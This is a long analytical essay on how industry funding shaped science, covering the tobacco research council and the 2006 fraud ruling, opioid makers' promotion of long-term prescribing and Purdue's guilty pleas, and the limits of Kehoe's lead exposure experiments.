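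In 1992 federal judge H. Lee Sarokin read some of the 1,500 documents on these projects that a company was trying to keep from a smoker who had sued it. He noticed that the council's ordinary grants generally had little to do with the main health questions about cigarettes, while the special projects dealt with them directly. He concluded that the companies gave the sensitive work to lawyers so that, if the results were unfavourable, they could hide them behind attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential.

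Theodor Sterling, an epidemiologist at Simon Fraser University in Canada, received $5.8 million between 1968 and 1990, more than any other special-project researcher. His critics say he concentrated on other factors that might explain the link between smoking and disease. Sterling told Science that his work was entirely independent and that until recently he had "no idea" that lawyers were involved. He may well have been telling the truth. He already doubted the official estimates of deaths from smoking, so the lawyers only had to keep paying him and did not need to influence him.

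In the 1980s the companies created the Center for Indoor Air Research, which awarded contracts for research on second-hand smoke and other indoor pollutants. It spent about $20 million in the five years to 1996. Michael Guerin, a chemist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had received more than $1 million from the center and the council. He did not think companies deliberately funded work that would cause them trouble, but he said they accepted his group's results. He asked, "why not have them pay for it rather than the taxpayer?"

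### What the grantees believed

For *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards*, Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues (1991) asked scientists with council grants about the dangers of smoking. The vast majority believed that it was addictive and caused a wide range of serious, often fatal, diseases. Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes* reports that 93% "strongly believe" that smoking causes most deaths from lung cancer. These answers suggest that the money did not work by persuading scientists that smoking was safe.

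The survey shows that the programme could continue for decades without changing its scientists' minds, but it came a quarter of a century after the Surgeon General's report, so it can't show what grantees thought in 1955. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist and one of the industry's largest beneficiaries, called his own emphysema "almost certainly tobacco-caused". Philip Morris was to give his new institute $15 million a year for 15 years. He regarded the money as a gift for basic research and saw no reason to refuse it.

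The companies benefited mainly from the scientists' names. In 1994 James Glenn, the council's president, told Congress that in his personal view nobody had been able to show that smoking in itself caused any disease. He also pointed out that three of the council's grantees, including Varmus, had gone on to win Nobel Prizes. Another of the three, Baruj Benacerraf, said there was no evidence that he had personally received council money, which had supported members of his department. Varmus said he had taken the money when his laboratory was deeply in debt, and that even then he did not want the industry "laying claim to me".

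A committee at Massachusetts General Hospital concluded in 1994 that the council had exploited its grantees' reputations without directly interfering in their research. The hospital then barred its researchers from taking the council's money. The advisory board could have objected publicly to how the industry used its work, but Warner (1991) noted in *Tobacco industry scientific advisors* that the board had never taken a public stance against the industry's position.

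The council also sometimes played down unwelcome results that its grantees published. In 1979 Gary Friedman, an epidemiologist in California, reported in a council-funded study that smokers had more heart disease than non-smokers. The council did not stop him from publishing, but it issued a press release saying that he had not suggested cause and effect, and that smoking "may or may not be hazardous". Friedman thought the release was inappropriate for a supposedly unbiased funder, though he disagreed with critics who said that the council had "trashed" him.

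### What the companies knew, and the judgment of 2006

Some people in the industry lost faith in its public position early on. A 1958 internal document from the cigarette maker Liggett & Myers described how the committee had discredited itself by repeating "not proven" as evidence to the contrary mounted. The companies were still making much the same argument four decades later.

The US Justice Department sued the main cigarette companies in 1999 under racketeering laws written mainly for organised crime. On 17 August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers in most of the ways the government alleged. She found that even before 1964 the companies had privately recognised the growing evidence that smoking caused disease, and that they had jointly and falsely denied it in public. She called the research committee "a sophisticated public relations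 vehicle".

Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections and to stop using terms such as "light" and "low tar", but she imposed no large payment. The government had at one point asked for $130 billion for programmes to help smokers quit, and later cut its overall demand to $14.5 billion, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. Kessler regretted that an appeals court had limited the penalties she could impose, the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports. Philip Morris said that neither the law nor the evidence supported the ruling. An appeals court upheld the ruling in part in 2009.

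The research bodies had already closed. The companies agreed to dissolve the council in a May 1998 settlement with the state of Minnesota, and it formally dissolved that November. A wider settlement with the states that year also shut down the Center for Indoor Air Research and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group.

No one could have put this case together from the scientific literature alone. A published paper normally gives its methods and results, and sometimes its funder, but not who chose the question or what the funder hoped to do with the answer. Readers could check the statistics in Sterling's papers, but they couldn't learn from them that lawyers had selected his project, because by his own account Sterling didn't know it either. Kessler's finding of fraud likewise depended on the companies' internal documents.

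### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and the dispute over nicotine research

Kessler also banned the American companies from re-creating the research bodies. The American litigation did not bind Philip Morris International, which sells cigarettes outside the United States. In 2017 it launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and pledged nearly $1 billion to it. The foundation focused on "tobacco harm reduction", the idea that smokers who can't or won't give up nicotine should switch to less dangerous products such as e-cigarettes, which Philip Morris International also sells.

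*Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) draws on four years of monitoring the foundation's website, tax returns, publications and other material. The researchers found that the foundation's original agreement with the company made the funding conditional on research into harm reduction. The agreement also described the foundation as "free from influence" by the company. In 2020 the parties changed this to "free from improper influence" and added that the foundation could exchange information with its funder. Legg and colleagues take these changes as a sign that the company was exerting influence. The new wording allowed contact between the two, but only internal correspondence could show how they used that contact.

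The researchers also classified the foundation's papers using a list of seven kinds of "safe" research that benefit an industry, and found examples of all seven. Two of the researchers had helped create the list, and some of its categories are very broad. For example, a paper that recommends e-cigarettes to smokers counts as safe research for the industry whether or not its advice is correct. Their evidence about publishing is stronger. In 2020 the journal *Drugs and Alcohol Today* ran nine papers on the world tobacco treaty, all by the foundation's staff or grantees. Both the chief editor and the guest editor had financial links to the foundation that the journal did not disclose. The publisher later attached a formal warning to all nine papers.

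Many institutions now refuse tobacco money, including medical journals, cancer charities, universities and conferences. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* (Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) lists examples and reports that Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco sent people to at least 213 scientific meetings between 2012 and 2021. In 2024 Braun and colleagues counted 3,186 papers with tobacco industry funding since 2008. The annual number rose from 166 in 2009 to 413 in 2021. Chemistry was the most common subject, and public and occupational health accounted for less than 2% of the subject labels. Braun and colleagues advised scientists and the public to be sceptical of such research. The pattern resembles agenda steering, but companies that grow and process a crop have ordinary reasons to study chemistry, and China's state tobacco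 company funded 37% of the papers.

When two American lung journals banned industry-funded papers in 1995, the editors of the *British Medical Journal* called the policy "misguided". They warned that reviewers would reach biased conclusions if journals systematically suppressed some studies. Some of the BMJ group's journals have since adopted bans. H. Tristram Engelhardt, a philosopher of medicine, argued that journals should judge the science on its merits and not act as "moral police". The case for publishing industry-funded studies is stronger for new nicotine products than it was for cigarettes, because much of the evidence about their effects comes from researchers with industry ties. A journal that excludes those studies may have little left to publish on whether a product is safer than smoking.

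Most of the council's papers were good, so judging each one on its merits would not have revealed what was wrong with the council. Readers needed to know who had chosen the questions and which results the companies had kept back. A company that wants journals to accept its e-cigarette studies could provide this information by registering every study before it starts and publishing the results whatever they are.

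## Opioids: payments, professional societies and the official label

The case for long-term opioid treatment began with a few small papers by practising doctors. Opioid makers had no equivalent of the Kettering Laboratory or the tobacco research council, but over the next two decades they paid to spread the papers' claims through sales visits, courses, professional societies and patient groups. In time, organisations with no product to sell were repeating these claims.

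### The clinical evidence

In the early 1980s, many doctors feared addiction and were unwilling to prescribe opioids long-term to patients who were not dying. Russell Portenoy and Kathleen Foley, who treated cancer pain at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, thought some of these patients could benefit. In *Chronic use of opioid analgesics in non-malignant pain* (1986), they reviewed the cases of 38 people who had taken opioids for pain not caused by cancer, half of them for at least four years. Pain relief was acceptable for 24 of the 38. Only two had been difficult to manage, and both had a history of drug abuse. Portenoy and Foley concluded that long-term treatment could be safe and humane for people with intractable pain and no history of drug abuse.

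The study had no comparison group, so it could not show how the patients would have done without opioids. Few of the patients had gained much in their work or social lives. Two-thirds took low doses, equivalent to less than 20 milligrams of morphine a day, so the results were weak evidence about the much higher doses that became common later.

Companies nevertheless used the paper to support a general claim that opioids work for chronic pain. In *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024) searched an archive of documents from opioid lawsuits for citations of 15 medical articles, including this one, and found 3,666 documents that cited at least one. In one of these documents, a template for answering doctors' worries about addiction, Purdue misdescribed a 1980 letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick about hospital patients. The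 researchers chose articles that supported claims now considered inaccurate, so the total can't show how often companies cited better evidence.

In 1989 David Weissman and J. David Haddox based an even more influential idea on a single patient, a 17-year-old with leukaemia who was in hospital with pneumonia and chest pain. His doctors gave him 5 milligrams of morphine every four to six hours if he asked for it. After a few days he was requesting particular drugs, asking for doses early, and moaning and grimacing to get them. Weissman and Haddox called this "pseudoaddiction". They argued that he was in pain rather than addicted, and that his doctors had caused the behaviour by giving him too little pain relief.

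They may well have been right about him, but the concept changed how a doctor would respond to other patients who behaved the same way. Repeated demands for more of an opioid are a warning sign of addiction, and a doctor would normally hesitate to increase the dose. If the doctor suspected pseudoaddiction, the recommended treatment was more of the drug, and the suspicion counted as confirmed if the patient then calmed down. Greene and Chambers (2015) point out in *Pseudoaddiction* that addicted people also stop seeking drugs for a while after they get them, so the test could not distinguish the two conditions.

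Some supporters also discounted other evidence of addiction, such as a urine test that found illegal drugs. One group proposed diagnosing addiction and pseudoaddiction from the same list of symptoms. A patient with three or more symptoms would be diagnosed with pseudoaddiction if they were trying to control pain, and with addiction otherwise. But many people have both pain and an addiction, and withdrawal causes pain.

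Greene and Chambers found 224 publications that mentioned pseudoaddiction, and none had tested whether it existed. Most (206) accepted it. Of the 18 that examined the idea, 12 supported it and six did not. Four of the 12 disclosed drug-company funding, and none of the six did. These numbers are too small to show that funding determined the conclusions, and the 1989 paper listed no industry support. By 2011 some of the idea's supporters were writing that doctors had stretched it to cover too many patients. But Gupta and colleagues found that in 2014 a network of clinicians for homeless people still advised that pseudoaddiction "should be ruled out" before anyone diagnosed addiction.

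### How the sentence got onto the OxyContin label

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the label of every prescription drug, and the label limits what the company may claim in its advertising. OxyContin's first label stated that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". The theory was that releasing oxycodone slowly would not produce the sudden high that people who misuse drugs look for.

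Purdue applied for approval on 28 December 1994, and its draft label from that month did not contain the sentence. In February and March 1995, market researchers asked 40 doctors about using the drug for non-cancer pain. Some were worried about addiction, and Purdue later admitted in the *Agreed Statement of Facts* (US District Court for the Western District of Virginia, 2007) that the research had identified "abuse potential" as the drug's biggest drawback. The researchers recommended clinical studies and said sales could rise dramatically if these showed that people were less likely to abuse the new drug.

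Purdue did not do the studies before the launch. But by August 1995, the sentence was among the tracked changes in a draft the company sent back to the FDA, according to Marketplace's *How one sentence helped set off the opioid crisis* (2017), an investigation based partly on previously sealed court documents. The FDA approved the drug that December.

Nobody has established who wrote the sentence. Robert Reder, the Purdue executive who negotiated the label, testified that he believed the FDA had suggested it. He acknowledged writing the words "delayed absorption" in a draft, but thought he did so while on the phone with the agency. Curtis Wright, who led the FDA's review, did not remember who wrote the sentence. He took a job at Purdue two years after leaving the agency.

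Purdue Pharma (2017) maintained that the FDA had proposed the sentence and had good reasons to believe it. The company cited several studies in which faster-acting drugs appealed more to people who abused them. It also quoted FDA official John Jenkins, who told the Senate in 2002 that the agency had expected less abuse partly because MS Contin, an older slow-release morphine pill, had caused few reported problems. This makes it less likely that Purdue simply tricked the agency. But Jenkins said the slow release would prevent a rush when patients took the drug properly. Crushing the tablet could defeat the slow release, and Purdue's own study showed that a person could extract about 68% of the oxycodone from a crushed 10-milligram tablet for injection.

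Purdue had also been warned in October 1995, when an FDA medical officer wrote that OxyContin was as good as ordinary oxycodone and that he "would not allow a 'better' claim". Reder testified that the company saw no need to study abuse because the law already placed oxycodone in Schedule II, the most tightly restricted class of drugs with a medical use. Meanwhile, its sales representatives were using the label to suggest that OxyContin was safer than other drugs in that class.

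The FDA removed the sentence in July 2001 and added its strongest type of warning. By then Purdue had received about $2.8 billion from OxyContin.

### Two society statements and a policy for medical boards

In 1996 the American Academy of Pain Medicine and the American Pain Society adopted a joint statement, *The Use of Opioids for the Treatment of Chronic Pain*, and published it the next year. *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle* reports that the two societies argued opioids should have a role in treating chronic non-cancer pain, even as a first choice. Many states passed laws protecting doctors who prescribed opioids at high doses or for long periods.

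Haddox, who had helped coin "pseudoaddiction", chaired the committee that wrote the statement, and Portenoy was its consultant. States that later sued Purdue said Haddox was a paid speaker for the company at the time. He joined its staff in 1999. A family doctor who read the 1986 paper, the 1989 paper and the two national societies' statement would have seen three sources that agreed, and would have had little reason to notice that the same people had helped produce them. Gupta and colleagues found similar overlaps in authorship across the 15 articles they traced.

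In 2001 the two societies joined the American Society of Addiction Medicine in publishing definitions that separated addiction from physical dependence, in which suddenly stopping a drug causes withdrawal. Kolodny and Bohler describe the document as industry-funded and say it separated the two conditions too sharply. Withdrawal is one reason people keep taking opioids, so a patient who can't bear to stop may already be developing an addiction.

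Dependence does differ from addiction. A patient can go through withdrawal after surgery without ever craving the drug, and the standard psychiatric manual still excludes withdrawal as a sign of addiction in people who take opioids under medical supervision. The mistake was to treat dependence as harmless because it was not addiction.

The definitions soon affected how doctors could be disciplined. In 2004 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which had accepted millions of dollars from opioid makers, issued a model policy that made a similar distinction and, for the first time, made undertreating pain punishable. Boards across the country adopted it, so doctors now risked discipline for prescribing too little as well as too much.

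### Sponsored education and patient groups

Purdue held conferences on pain for more than 5,000 doctors, pharmacists and nurses and recruited them as speakers, according to *Health(care) in the Crisis*. A doctor who attended a local talk would hear a colleague instead of a sales representative. The sales force grew from 318 people to 671, and its list of target doctors grew from 33,000 to 94,000. *Harmful Marketing* reports that sales staff earned an average salary of $55,000 plus annual bonuses of $15,000 to $240,000.

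Most doctors must also take regular courses to keep their licences. Gupta and colleagues found the 15 articles cited in many of these courses, most of which had financial support from opioid companies. One course, paid for by several drug companies, taught doctors to use the Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire meant to identify patients likely to misuse the drugs. Later research suggested that such questionnaires did not identify these patients very well, so a doctor who trusted one could wrongly feel safe prescribing to everyone who scored as low risk.

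When reports of OxyContin abuse multiplied, Purdue responded with more education. Its ten-point plan of May 2001 included sponsoring over 300 programmes for health professionals. These may have taught useful ways to prevent theft and illegal sales, but they also gave the company a large role in explaining what had gone wrong with its product.

Opioid manufacturers also funded patient advocacy groups. *Fueling an Epidemic*, a February 2018 report by Senator Claire McCaskill's Democratic staff on a US Senate committee, found that Purdue and four other manufacturers had given nearly $9 million to 14 patient groups and professional societies between 2012 and 2017. Doctors affiliated with the groups had received more than $1.6 million from the same companies since 2013. Several of the groups had opposed the CDC's efforts to limit opioid prescribing.

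Opioid prescribing had stopped rising by 2012, so these payments can't explain its growth. They are better evidence of how the industry supported opposition to efforts to correct it. A donation also doesn't show that a group changed its position to get the money, since companies would give to groups that already agreed with them. But those groups could then afford more staff and publicity than groups that didn't agree.

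### The World Health Organization guidelines

In May 2019, two members of Congress, Katherine Clark and Hal Rogers, accused Purdue of using groups it funded to influence two World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines. According to *Clark, Rogers release report exposing Purdue Pharma's corrupting influence* (Office of Congresswoman Katherine Clark, 2019), which summarises their report, the 2011 guideline repeated a claim that fewer than 1% of patients become dependent on opioids. The 2012 guideline set no maximum dose of strong opioids for children, although US agencies had found that fatal overdoses rose steeply in adults prescribed the equivalent of more than 90 milligrams of morphine a day.

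A research group at the University of Wisconsin accepted more than $1.6 million from Purdue between 1999 and 2010. The group worked with WHO and in 2000 wrote an earlier version of the 2011 guidance.

WHO withdrew both documents the next month. Its *Statement on pain management guidance* (2019) cited concerns about "perceived conflicts of interest" that some of the experts had declared, and advice that no longer matched the evidence. It did not say that Purdue had shaped the text. Several palliative care organisations rejected the accusation in their *Joint Position Statement on the decision by WHO to withdraw guidance documents* (2019). They said that no company had started, funded or influenced the guidelines, and that the two congressional offices had not contacted them before publishing.

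The 1% claim was wrong regardless of who supplied it. The objection to the children's guideline is weaker, because the overdose figures came from adults and the guideline was for children with medical illnesses. WHO itself warned that people in poorer countries had very little access to medicine for moderate and severe pain. In its *WMA Resolution on the Revocation of WHO Guidelines on Opioid Use* (2019, reaffirmed October 2024), the World Medical Association objected that the withdrawal had left doctors without support in countries that had no rules of their own.

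### What Purdue admitted

The clearest evidence of deliberate deception comes from Purdue's two guilty pleas. In May 2007 an affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, admitted that some supervisors and employees had marketed OxyContin as less addictive than other painkillers "with the intent to defraud or mislead". Some sales representatives had told doctors that patients could stop taking the drug suddenly without withdrawal. Others had drawn their own graphs falsely showing that OxyContin avoided the highs and lows of faster-acting opioids.

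The agreed facts also include a case of selective reporting. In a Purdue study of people with osteoarthritis, patients took scheduled breaks from the drug. According to the article published in March 2000, no withdrawal syndrome occurred during these breaks, and patients taking less than 60 milligrams a day could stop without tapering. But a British affiliate had already sent Purdue a list of eight patients with possible withdrawal symptoms, cautioning that some might instead have been in pain again. In February 2001, a second review identified 11 such patients.

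The next month, an employee asked whether to write up the withdrawal data or whether doing so would "add to the current negative press". A supervisor replied, "I would not write it up at this point." Between the second review and the end of June, the company sent its sales representatives 10,615 copies of the original article. In August 2026 the journal, now called *JAMA Internal Medicine*, declined an author's request to retract the article, according to Retraction Watch's *JAMA journal won’t retract oxycodone paper despite author request, citing no ‘falsification’*.

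The company paid about $600 million in 2007, and three executives paid about $35 million. The executives pleaded guilty only to misdemeanours, which did not require proof that they knew about the false marketing.

In a confidential 2006 report, prosecutors wrote that Purdue had known of "significant" abuse in the drug's first years and concealed it, according to *Origins of an epidemic*. Purdue says it first learned of unusual levels of abuse in February 2000, from the US attorney in Maine. The 2007 plea ended the case without a trial, so no jury decided which account was true.

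In 2020 Purdue Pharma itself pleaded guilty to three federal crimes, as part of a settlement that PBS put at more than $8 billion. It admitted misleading the Drug Enforcement Administration about its efforts to stop illegal diversion of its drugs, paying doctors through a speaker programme to prescribe more of them, and paying a medical software company to prompt doctors to do so. Neither plea established that the professional societies or the WHO experts had acted dishonestly.

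Thousands of lawsuits from states, local governments and individuals had meanwhile pushed Purdue into bankruptcy. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a settlement that would have shielded the Sackler family, Purdue's owners, from claims by people who had not agreed to it. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge, Sean Lane, approved a new settlement worth $7.4 billion. Most of the money is from the Sacklers, who deny wrongdoing and have not faced criminal charges. On 28 October 2026 Lane refused to stop the sale of the Connecticut mansion of Richard Sackler, a former head of Purdue. The proceeds are to go towards the settlement. *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the judge did not rule out evicting Sackler and his wife.

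### New documents in 2025 and 2026

Much of what is known about the companies' methods comes from the Opioid Industry Documents Archive, which the University of California, San Francisco, and Johns Hopkins University run together. It grew from just over 4 million documents at the end of 2024 to more than 6.6 million in February 2026. The additions include files from the manufacturers Teva, Allergan and Endo. The Purdue settlement could add more than 30 million documents (UCSF Industry Documents Library, *March 2025 Updates*, 2025). In May 2026, groups with claims against Purdue named their representatives on the board that will oversee the release of the Purdue documents (Sullivan, *Members Of Purdue Public Record Disclosure Board Named*, 2026).

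In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush. In *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, DiMario, Knight and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 internal documents from the archive and found that Purdue had first proposed such a version to protect its patents from Endo's cheaper copy. After Purdue won its patent case in 2006, it slowed the work until 2009, when new regulation made the change commercially attractive again. The timing suggests that Purdue released the safer pill when it did because of competition, though it may also have wanted to protect its customers.

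Other studies show how companies organised support that appeared to come from outside the industry. Janssen's Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition aimed to increase prescribing to military veterans, and its methods included ghostwriting scientific literature, according to *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and Opioid Marketing to Veterans*. The study documented the coalition's goals but could not establish its effect on prescribing. The manufacturer Mallinckrodt set up an Alliance for Balanced Pain Management in the mid-2010s and recruited independent organisations to it. Tavares, Wakefield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding pharmaceutical industry coalitions*, found that it sought to place responsibility for opioid misuse on doctors and patients.

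### Undertreated pain and the later correction

Many patients, including people with cancer, were getting too little pain relief when doctors began promoting wider prescribing. *From Opioid Pain Management to Opioid Crisis in the USA* traces the first increase in prescribing, which began before OxyContin went on sale, to efforts to help these patients. A doctor who had watched patients suffer because colleagues feared addiction would have found the reassuring papers easy to believe, even without a speaking fee. Portenoy told the Wall Street Journal in 2012 that, by the standards of that year, he supposed he had taught misinformation.

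The advocates' sincerity also made the companies' job easier, as Theodor Sterling's had for the tobacco lawyers. Undertreatment of pain justified looking for better treatments, but it did not show that high doses of opioids were safe for years at a time, and the studies needed to show that were missing.

Some clinicians and patients say the correction then went too far. After the CDC's 2016 guideline, some doctors, insurers and states treated its cautions about dose as fixed limits, and some patients who had taken opioids for years had to cut down quickly or stop. In 2019 the FDA warned that stopping opioids suddenly had led to serious harm, including suicide. The CDC revised its guideline in 2022 to discourage rigid limits and abrupt reductions.

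Kolodny and Bohler object to describing these patients as doing well until regulators interfered. They argue that many were already addicted, and that the harm began when doctors started them on opioids so readily. But they also warn that patients whose doctors stop prescribing may face severe withdrawal or turn to the far more dangerous illegal supply. The two sides disagree about how much the drugs were helping, but both have reason to oppose cutting patients off suddenly. A doctor who believed dependence was clinically unimportant would have had little idea how hard it could be for patients to stop.

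## Industry experiments that could not detect the harm

Companies could also answer their critics with experiments. Many were carefully done, and their results were often accurate, but some were insensitive tests, meaning their design could not have detected the harm in question. A bathroom scale may weigh people accurately and still not register a letter. Similarly, a study that finds no harm is good evidence of safety only if it would probably have detected any harm that existed.

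The most elaborate example is the series of experiments on human volunteers that Robert Kehoe ran at the Kettering Laboratory, mostly with the lead industry's money.

### The balance experiments

Kehoe wanted to know how much lead adults take in, excrete and retain. Stanley Gross, a toxicologist who had worked at the laboratory, later compiled the results. Ethyl and Kehoe paid for part of this work, and an Ethyl employee helped with the statistics. *Oral and Inhalation Lead Exposures in Human Subjects* (Gross, 1979) covers 16 paid adults whom the laboratory studied for a total of more than 21,000 days between 1937 and 1972. The 15 men and one woman were aged 22 to 55 and included students, merchants, a farmer and a welder.

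The volunteers carried collection containers everywhere and saved their urine, faeces and a duplicate of everything they ate and drank. They also gave blood about once a week. Four of the men swallowed a lead solution with their meals, one each at 300, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 µg a day. The other twelve volunteers did office or laboratory work in ten-foot cubical rooms with airlocks. For most of them, the staff filled the air with fine lead particles by burning tetraethyl lead with gas. The air contained roughly 10 to 150 µg of lead per cubic metre (µg/m³), and the volunteers usually spent 3 to 13 hours a day in it.

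Gross calculated each volunteer's lead balance with a simple formula:

balance = lead in food − (lead in faeces + lead in urine)

If food is the only source of lead, a positive balance means that the body is storing lead and a negative balance means that it is losing lead. But the volunteers in the chambers also inhaled lead, and the formula left this out of their intake while counting whatever part of it they excreted. One of them, a 55-year-old merchant with the initials JUS, spent seven hours a day, five days a week, in air with about 143 µg/m³ of lead for more than two years. His food contained an average of 218 µg of lead a day, his faeces about 364 and his urine 45, so the formula gives a balance of 218 − (364 + 45), or −191 µg a day. (Gross's own average, based on individual collections, was −171.) By this measure JUS was losing lead, but his blood lead rose from 21 to 32 µg per 100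 grams.

Gross explained this limitation and expected balances to fall when people breathed more lead. But the average balance was already −32 µg a day in the months before the volunteers received any experimental lead. People can't lose lead indefinitely, so the volunteers must have been inhaling it elsewhere or excreting lead they had stored earlier. Gross calculated that air alone would explain the figure only if it contained about 10 µg/m³ of lead, more than five times what he expected. He could not determine the cause. A method with an unexplained error of this size could detect a large daily gain of lead, but not the small gains that add up over a lifetime.

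Doctors other than Kehoe examined the volunteers regularly and found no harm. They asked about digestion, nerves and muscles, and checked blood pressure, reflexes, hand strength and blood cells. Gross's list of examinations contains no test of memory, attention or reasoning. No children took part, so the experiments could not have revealed damage to a child's brain. Gross also warned that the results for swallowed lead probably did not apply to children, who seem to absorb more of the lead in their food.

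Sixteen people were also too few to rule out illness in adults. If these doses made 17% of adults ill, or roughly one in six, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.83¹⁶) that all 16 volunteers stayed well.

Kehoe had good reasons for most of these choices. He could not ethically have given lead to children or kept dosing adults until they became ill. He wanted to set standards for doctors and factories, so healthy adults were sensible subjects, and the highest chamber concentration matched the workplace limit of the time. Gross had grounds for calling this the most extensive study of its kind. The experiments became misleading when people used them to judge whether lead was safe for everyone else.

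### The exposed baseline

Before they received any experimental lead, the volunteers had an average blood lead level of 25 µg per 100 grams, about seven times the value the CDC now uses to identify the most exposed young children. Kehoe compared each volunteer's results during the experiment with his results before it. This is an exposed baseline, in which the comparison group already carries the exposure being studied, so a harmful level looks normal. The experiments could therefore show the effects of additional lead, but not the effects of the lead already in the volunteers' blood.

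The problem was worst for SW, the garage owner who swallowed an extra 300 µg of lead a day. His blood lead averaged 40 before the experiment, the highest of all the volunteers, and 39 during it. But his lead balance showed that he was storing lead, and Gross thought it was going into his bones. Kehoe estimated that SW was gaining about 8 milligrams a year. If he had started with 100 milligrams in his body, the amount would have doubled in 12.5 years. Kehoe considered this risk negligible because some ordinary people already carried that much, which assumed that a common amount of lead was a safe one.

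He had used similar comparisons before. According to Needleman, Kehoe found lead in workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle tetraethyl lead, and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. Critics objected that the factory had contaminated these workers too. Kehoe then went to a village outside Mexico City and found lead in the residents. He also found it in their dishes, but did not think this changed his conclusion.

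It should have made Kehoe more cautious, because lead-based glazes can release lead into food. In a much later survey in Mexico by the environmental organisation Pure Earth, 46% of people who often used lead-glazed pottery had elevated blood lead, compared with 11% of those who said they didn't use it. The villagers lived far from the Dayton factory, but they were still exposed to lead from a man-made source. Clair Patterson later made this confusion between common and natural lead levels the centre of his attack on Kehoe's work.

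The balance experiments contained evidence that the baseline was not natural. The four men who began between 1937 and 1943 had an average starting blood lead of about 32, while the twelve people who began in 1950 or later averaged about 22. Over the whole period, lead in the volunteers' ordinary food fell from about 300 µg a day to about 100. Kehoe attributed the drop in food lead mainly to less contamination during processing and handling. If so, most of the lead in the earlier diet had come from human activity. Some of the measured drop in blood lead may have occurred because Kehoe's staff had become better at keeping stray lead out of samples. But a level that could fall by a third in a few decades was a poor guide to how much lead the human body naturally contains.

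### The threshold of 80

The volunteers could not show how much lead it takes to make someone ill, because Kehoe stopped the experiments before anyone became ill. He got his threshold mainly from factory workers and hospital patients. Kehoe (1960), in *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease*, a lecture given in Britain, said that he and his colleagues had never seen even the mildest poisoning begin in a child or adult whose blood lead was below about 80 µg per 100 grams. (Kovarik gives Kehoe's threshold for children as 60, but in this lecture he applied the same figure to both.)

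This would be strong evidence if doctors had diagnosed lead poisoning without knowing the patient's blood lead. But Kehoe wanted them to use the blood test when making the diagnosis. He told his audience that unusual symptoms lost their potential significance when tests showed little exposure. Suppose a battery worker with headaches and stomach pain had a blood lead of 60. A doctor following this advice would look for another cause, and the worker would then count as one more person with a blood lead of 60 who did not have lead poisoning.

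Kehoe recognised the danger, saying that nobody could, "without self-deceit", use the illness to find the harmful range of blood lead and also use that range to define the illness. But he then defended a gradual version of the same procedure, in which researchers hold one variable constant while studying another. He said thousands of observations had put the connection between test results and symptoms on an "unassailable basis".

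Kehoe's defence required an independent way to recognise mild poisoning. He had one candidate, a rise in the urine of porphyrins, which the body makes while producing the red pigment in blood. He thought this was probably the first sign of poisoning, and he had not found it in workers whose exposure he classed as safe. That supported his threshold for one early effect, but not for effects he had no test for. He conceded that further research might identify toxic effects that were "not now recognizable".

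The evidence was weakest for children. The laboratory's records from 1928 to 1955 included 128 poisoned children, 35 of whom had died. Many had swallowed flakes of old paint. Kehoe knew that these were the most serious cases. He said that doctors rarely saw or recognised milder poisoning in small children, that parents mostly brought in children whose brains were already affected, and that most cases almost certainly went unrecognised. He was right, but if doctors were missing the milder cases, the lack of diagnosed children below his threshold of 80 was weak evidence that lower levels were safe.

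Kehoe then applied the threshold to the experiments by extrapolating three volunteers' rising blood lead to estimate when each would have reached 80. The man on the largest dose would have needed about eight months, the man on 2,000 µg about four years, and the man on 1,000 µg between seven and a half and nine years. From these estimates and SW's results, he concluded that an adult could probably take in 600 µg a day for many years without danger.

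These estimates may have overestimated how fast blood lead would rise. Gross thought that blood lead in the two men on the middle doses had already levelled off, at averages of 53 and 60, in which case it might never have reached 80. But accurately predicting when someone will reach 80 is little use if harm begins far below that level. In the same lecture, Kehoe said that the public's absorption of lead from all sources was "attended by no hazard".

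### How much lead in the air reaches the blood

The safety of leaded gasoline also depended on how much lead in street air raised the lead in people's blood. Gross averaged each volunteer's exposure in the chamber over the whole week, so forty hours at 150 µg/m³ became a continuous exposure of about 36 µg/m³. He then fitted a straight line to data from 43 periods of exposure, in which blood lead rose by 0.57 µg per 100 grams for every additional µg/m³ in the air.

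The slope looked reassuring because it implied that a person with a blood lead of 25 could breathe air with 26 µg/m³ of lead and still reach only about 40 (25 + 0.57 × 26), which doctors then considered normal. Gross noted that this air concentration was more than 12 times the level in most cities.

But he had required the line to pass through zero, so that no added lead in the air meant no rise in the blood. This is a reasonable assumption, but it affects how much each result counts. If *x* is the lead in the air and *y* is the rise in blood lead, the slope of the best-fitting line through zero is

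slope = Σ*xy* / Σ*x*²

This is the same as averaging the individual slopes, *y*/*x*, with each weighted by *x*². A period at 30 µg/m³ therefore counts a hundred times as much as one at 3. The low exposures most resembled city air, and Gross acknowledged that his method greatly reduced their influence.

The records of NK, a 50-year-old woodworker, suggest how much this could matter. His blood lead averaged 20 before the experiment. It averaged 29 in his last period of exposure, when he breathed an average of 4 µg/m³, although his food contained slightly less lead than at the start. After the exposure ended, his blood lead fell to 23 even though the lead in his food rose by more than half. A rise of 9 for 4 µg/m³ is a slope of about 2.3, four times the slope Gross calculated for the whole group.

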